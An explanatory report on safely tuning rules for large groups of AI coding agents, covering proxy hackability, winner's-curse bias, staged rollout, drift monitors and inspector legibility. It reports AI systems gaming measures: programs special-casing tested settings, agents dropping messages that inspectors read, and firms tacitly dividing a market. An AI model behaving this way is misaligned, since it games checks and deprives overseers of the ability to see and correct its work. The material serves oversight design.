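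It is also hard to tell which omissions are safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "hackable" if a change in behaviour could raise its score while lowering the real value. They imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the score while lowering the real value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2 together. Roughly, the omitted details must matter less in total than any single detail that the proxy includes.

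For most objectives, this standard is impossible to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the real objective does, or if one of the two scores all behaviour equally. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although people may need to know the real objective to find it. This is one argument for letting the search choose from a short menu of settings instead of rewriting the rules freely. But the theorems concern one agent in a simple environment, so they don't directly apply to 1,000 agents.

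The definition is also very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the search would never find the behaviour that exploits it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the behaviour that scores best on it is worse in reality than some reference behaviour.

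The company can test that against its current rules. Inspectors could compare 100 pairs of finished changes, one from each configuration, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. At half an hour per change, this takes 100 hours. If the configurations were equally good, inspectors would prefer the change made under the current rules in 60 or more pairs only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be a serious warning. The test covers only what inspectors can see in a finished change.

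### Limiting the search instead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to make an incomplete objective safer. One is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example, agents would have to keep 80 hours for documentation and improve their changes without using any of that time. Nobody can protect an attribute they haven't thought of, but the company could approximate this approach by limiting how far a new configuration may change anything it already measures.

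People could also update the objective as conditions change. At 20 hours on changes, an extra hour there is worth about 1.1, compared with about 0.6 for documentation, so asking for more time on changes is right for now. At 50 hours the two are equal, and the managers should stop or change the objective. They have six reviews before the search reaches that point if it may move only 5 hours between reviews, but if it may move all 80 hours at once, they will find out only after it has passed 50.

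The proof that this works assumes that the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. It also assumes that the machine takes no more from the omitted attributes than the objective requires. Without that second assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the optimisation, and mention "quantilizers" as one alternative to taking the highest score. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better options. Suppose people write 1,000 rule sets, and one has a loophole that gives it the top score. A search for the highest score always picks that one, while a random choice from the best 100 picks it one time in 100. The company accepts a lower score in exchange for this protection. The protection is weaker when an editor keeps building on high scorers, because many of the best 100 may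 then share the loophole.

### How luck inflates the winning score

Even with a perfect objective, the winner probably looks better than it is. Suppose a search scores 30 equally good rule sets on two games each, and scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of two games has a standard deviation of 0.05 / √2, or about 0.035. The highest of 30 such averages is typically 2.04 standard deviations above the true value:

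expected overstatement = 2.04 × 0.05 / √2 = 0.07

These numbers are realistic for the grid game. Kumar and colleagues used two games per rule set during the search, and scores under the three general principles had a standard deviation of 0.05.

Playing more games per rule set would reduce the overstatement, but halving it takes four times as many games, 240 instead of 60. It takes much less work to play 10 new games with only the winning rule set. Those games weren't used to choose it, so their average isn't inflated, and the standard error of that average is only 0.016.

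The new games have to be separate from the old ones. Kumar and colleagues report an average of 0.556 over ten games for their seven rules, but two of the ten come from the search, where the rules scored 0.577. The eight fresh games therefore averaged

(10 × 0.556 − 2 × 0.577) / 8 = 0.551

The correction is small, and the rules still score far above the 0.332 for the rules Claude wrote. But the paper also gives 0.570 as the highest of the ten scores, which can't be right if two of them averaged 0.577.

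The overstatement can be much larger when a search reuses a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories. The loop kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items, and the researchers measured the final instructions' real accuracy on 600 other items. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

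Some loops reported progress when there was none. When Qwen3.5-4B started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Accuracy on the other items fell by 2.2 points for one task and didn't change for the second.

A separate test at the end worked better than requiring stronger evidence for each edit. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a small improvement takes a few hundred items. On the question-sorting task, loops that accepted only statistically significant improvements ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below loops that accepted any improvement, because they also rejected useful edits. Hu and Tang didn't test rules for groups of agents, whose scores may vary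 even more from run to run.

A company that plans to search again for every new model also needs to know how well the search usually does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the score of one winner. Its method freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. It uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the result, then averages the scores. The statistical guarantee covers the choice from that shortlist, but not whether another search would produce an equally good shortlist.

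### When agents leave less for people to read

Messages and gifts made up 62.2 per cent of the agents' actions in the grid game under the three general principles (about 112 of the 180 turns in a game), but 0.9 per cent under the winning rules (fewer than two turns). Kumar and colleagues describe one game in which the agents sent three messages, all about the same pile of stone.

An inspector who relied on messages would have almost nothing to read. That may not be a great loss here, since many of the earlier messages only announced that an agent was walking north, and the agents' actions also became more regular and easier to predict. But under the winning rules, agents may message everyone only about a rich find. If an agent saw another one cheating, no rule would direct it to report this, and one would discourage it from speaking.

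Informing people did not raise the score, and each message used up a turn, so the search could raise the score by removing messages. Three versions from the same search suggest how much keeping some messages would have lowered the score.

| Version | Messages and gifts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 18 | 25% | 0.517 |
| Round 25 | 10% | 0.539 |
| Round 23, the winner | 0.4% | 0.577 |

Judging by these versions, requiring at least 10 per cent of actions to be messages or gifts would have lowered the score by about 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because each score comes from only two games and the versions also differ in other ways.

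Such a quota would be a poor constraint, because agents could meet it with empty messages. The company could instead make legibility, how easily people can follow what the agents are doing and why, a condition that every configuration has to meet:

- Software records every action, so that agents don't have to choose between working and reporting.
- Every change comes with a short reason that an inspector can compare with the record.
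- Messages to inspectors don't count against any budget, and no edit to the rules can restrict them.

The company should also test whether these records help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must be able to recognise when to act and have the power to do so. The company could plant 20 faults and require inspectors to find at least 16 from the records, with half an hour per fault. This would take 10 hours per rule set. Testing all of the roughly 90 rule sets in the grid search would take about 900 hours, or four and a half weeks of work for all five inspectors. Testing only five finalists would take 50 hours, which is feasible.

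Agents that don't message each other may still be coordinating. In the market experiment, the two firms couldn't communicate directly but still divided the market. An inspector therefore needs records of what the agents do as a group, such as their market shares, as well as anything they write.

### From the tests to the company

Fresh test runs show that a score wasn't luck, but a configuration may still work well only under the test conditions. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied searches in which language models improved programs for graphics chips. Nearly a third of the winning programs lost their advantage under settings the search hadn't used. Although nobody had asked the models to cheat, many of the programs checked for the tested settings and ran fast code for those, but slow or even faulty code for others.

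An inspector could find some of these tricks by reading the code. One program, for example, checked for the exact value that all the tests used. Another had no such check, but it contained a rewritten routine that doubled the speed in the tested mode and made an untested mode about three times slower. The model's explanations never mentioned the untested mode, so an inspector would have had to run the program under different conditions to discover the slowdown.

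Those conditions also have to stay secret from the editor. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the final test settings, and some models wrote special code for those settings. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared.

A company can't simulate every condition it will meet, so it should introduce new rules in stages. A few agents use the new configuration while the others keep the old one, and managers expand the trial only if nothing serious goes wrong. If a trial of n changes has no serious incidents, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as about 3 / n per change, with 95 per cent confidence.

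| Agents on the new rules for a week | Changes | Highest plausible incident rate | Incidents a week at that rate with all 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 30 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 0.012% | 6 |

The first stage can therefore rule out only a disaster. It can't confirm a small improvement, because distinguishing a fault rate of 4 per cent from one of 5 per cent takes about 3,400 changes under each configuration.

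A small trial will also miss problems that appear only when many agents run. If 100 agents each send the shared database 50 requests a minute, they use only a quarter of its capacity. The company could give them a separate copy of the database that fails at 2,000 requests a minute, a tenth of the normal limit. This would expose the overload before all 1,000 agents cause it.

Each stage takes 37 days, a week of work and 30 days of waiting, because the objective counts faults over 30 days. Three stages take 111 days. The company has to start again with each new model, since the best arrangement for one model can be among the worst for another. If it changes models every six months, it will spend more than half its time on trials and will be tempted to skip a stage.

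### Monitoring and going back

Once the rules are in force, agents can keep within their permissions while their behaviour gradually changes. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a monitor that compares the agents' recent actions with a reference period. One of its measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all types of action of recent share × ln(recent share / reference share)

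Suppose 90 per cent of the agents' actions used to be edits, 9 per cent tests and 1 per cent deletions. If the shares become 87, 12 and 1 per cent, the divergence is about 0.005. If they become 88, 8 and 4 per cent, it is about 0.026. The divergence is about five times as large in the second case because deletions, which were rare, have become four times as common.

New rules are meant to change the agents' behaviour, so the monitor will raise an alarm immediately if the company keeps the old reference period. If the company resets the reference period, anything the agents do wrong from the first day will count as normal. The inspectors therefore need to examine the first weeks under new rules especially closely.

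In Marín and Chaudhary's proposal, the automated system may tighten a limit or stop the agents, but it may never loosen a limit. Rollback, the return to an earlier configuration after something goes wrong, could break this rule and remove a protection, because the old configuration may have audited fewer changes or allowed more database requests. It is safer for the system to apply the stricter of the old and current versions of each setting until a person decides. Marín and Chaudhary leave measuring how well their system works to later research.

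Rolling back a configuration doesn't repair the work agents have already done under it. After a week with 100 agents on the new configuration, the company has 5,000 changes that may contain faults, and other agents may have built on them. It has to record which configuration produced each change, or it won't know which changes to check. It also can't undo a leak of customer data, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

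### Changing the objective and understanding the rules

Inspectors will often be the first to notice that the objective has left something out. They should be able to propose a change and stop the agents while managers consider it. The people who run the search shouldn't decide on the change alone, especially after seeing the results. If they try five versions of the objective and keep the one that makes their favourite configuration win, they are selecting for luck again. The managers should record each change and its reason before the next search begins, then compare the old and new rules under the new objective. Neither the search nor the agents should be able to block or delay the change.

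People can't responsibly approve rules without understanding how they work together, which is difficult even with seven rules. If agents followed the rules strictly in order, they would never send the messages that rule 6 allows. Rule 6 lets an agent message everyone if it finds a square with two or more units that its team needs. But an agent on such a square either carries something its team needs and must deposit it under rule 1, or doesn't and must gather under rule 3, and both rules rank above rule 6. Kumar and colleagues say that a person can read rule 6 and know exactly when agents will communicate, yet agents sent three of these messages in the game described earlier.

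A more serious problem is that the rule against attacking and stealing ranks last, below a rule that requires each agent to keep its deposits above those of its lowest teammate. An agent close to elimination could conclude that the higher rule justifies theft. No agent did so in the ten reported games, but an inspector should move the ban to the top and run the tests again.

Longer rule sets are much harder to check. Seven rules make 21 pairs, but 50 rules make 1,225. At one minute each, those 1,225 pairs would take an inspector more than 20 hours, and the 19,600 groups of three would take another 327. The company could set a maximum length, or accept a slightly lower score for a shorter set. It could also remove one rule at a time and test what remains. For the seven grid rules, this would take 70 games at ten games per removal. If removing a rule makes no difference, the rule may be unnecessary,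 or it may guard against a rare danger that didn't occur in the test.

Inspectors can test their understanding of the rules before they approve anything. They could write down what they expect agents to do in 20 unusual situations, such as a failed security test an hour before a deadline, and then test the agents in those situations. If five of their predictions are wrong, they don't yet understand the rules well enough to apply them to 1,000 agents.
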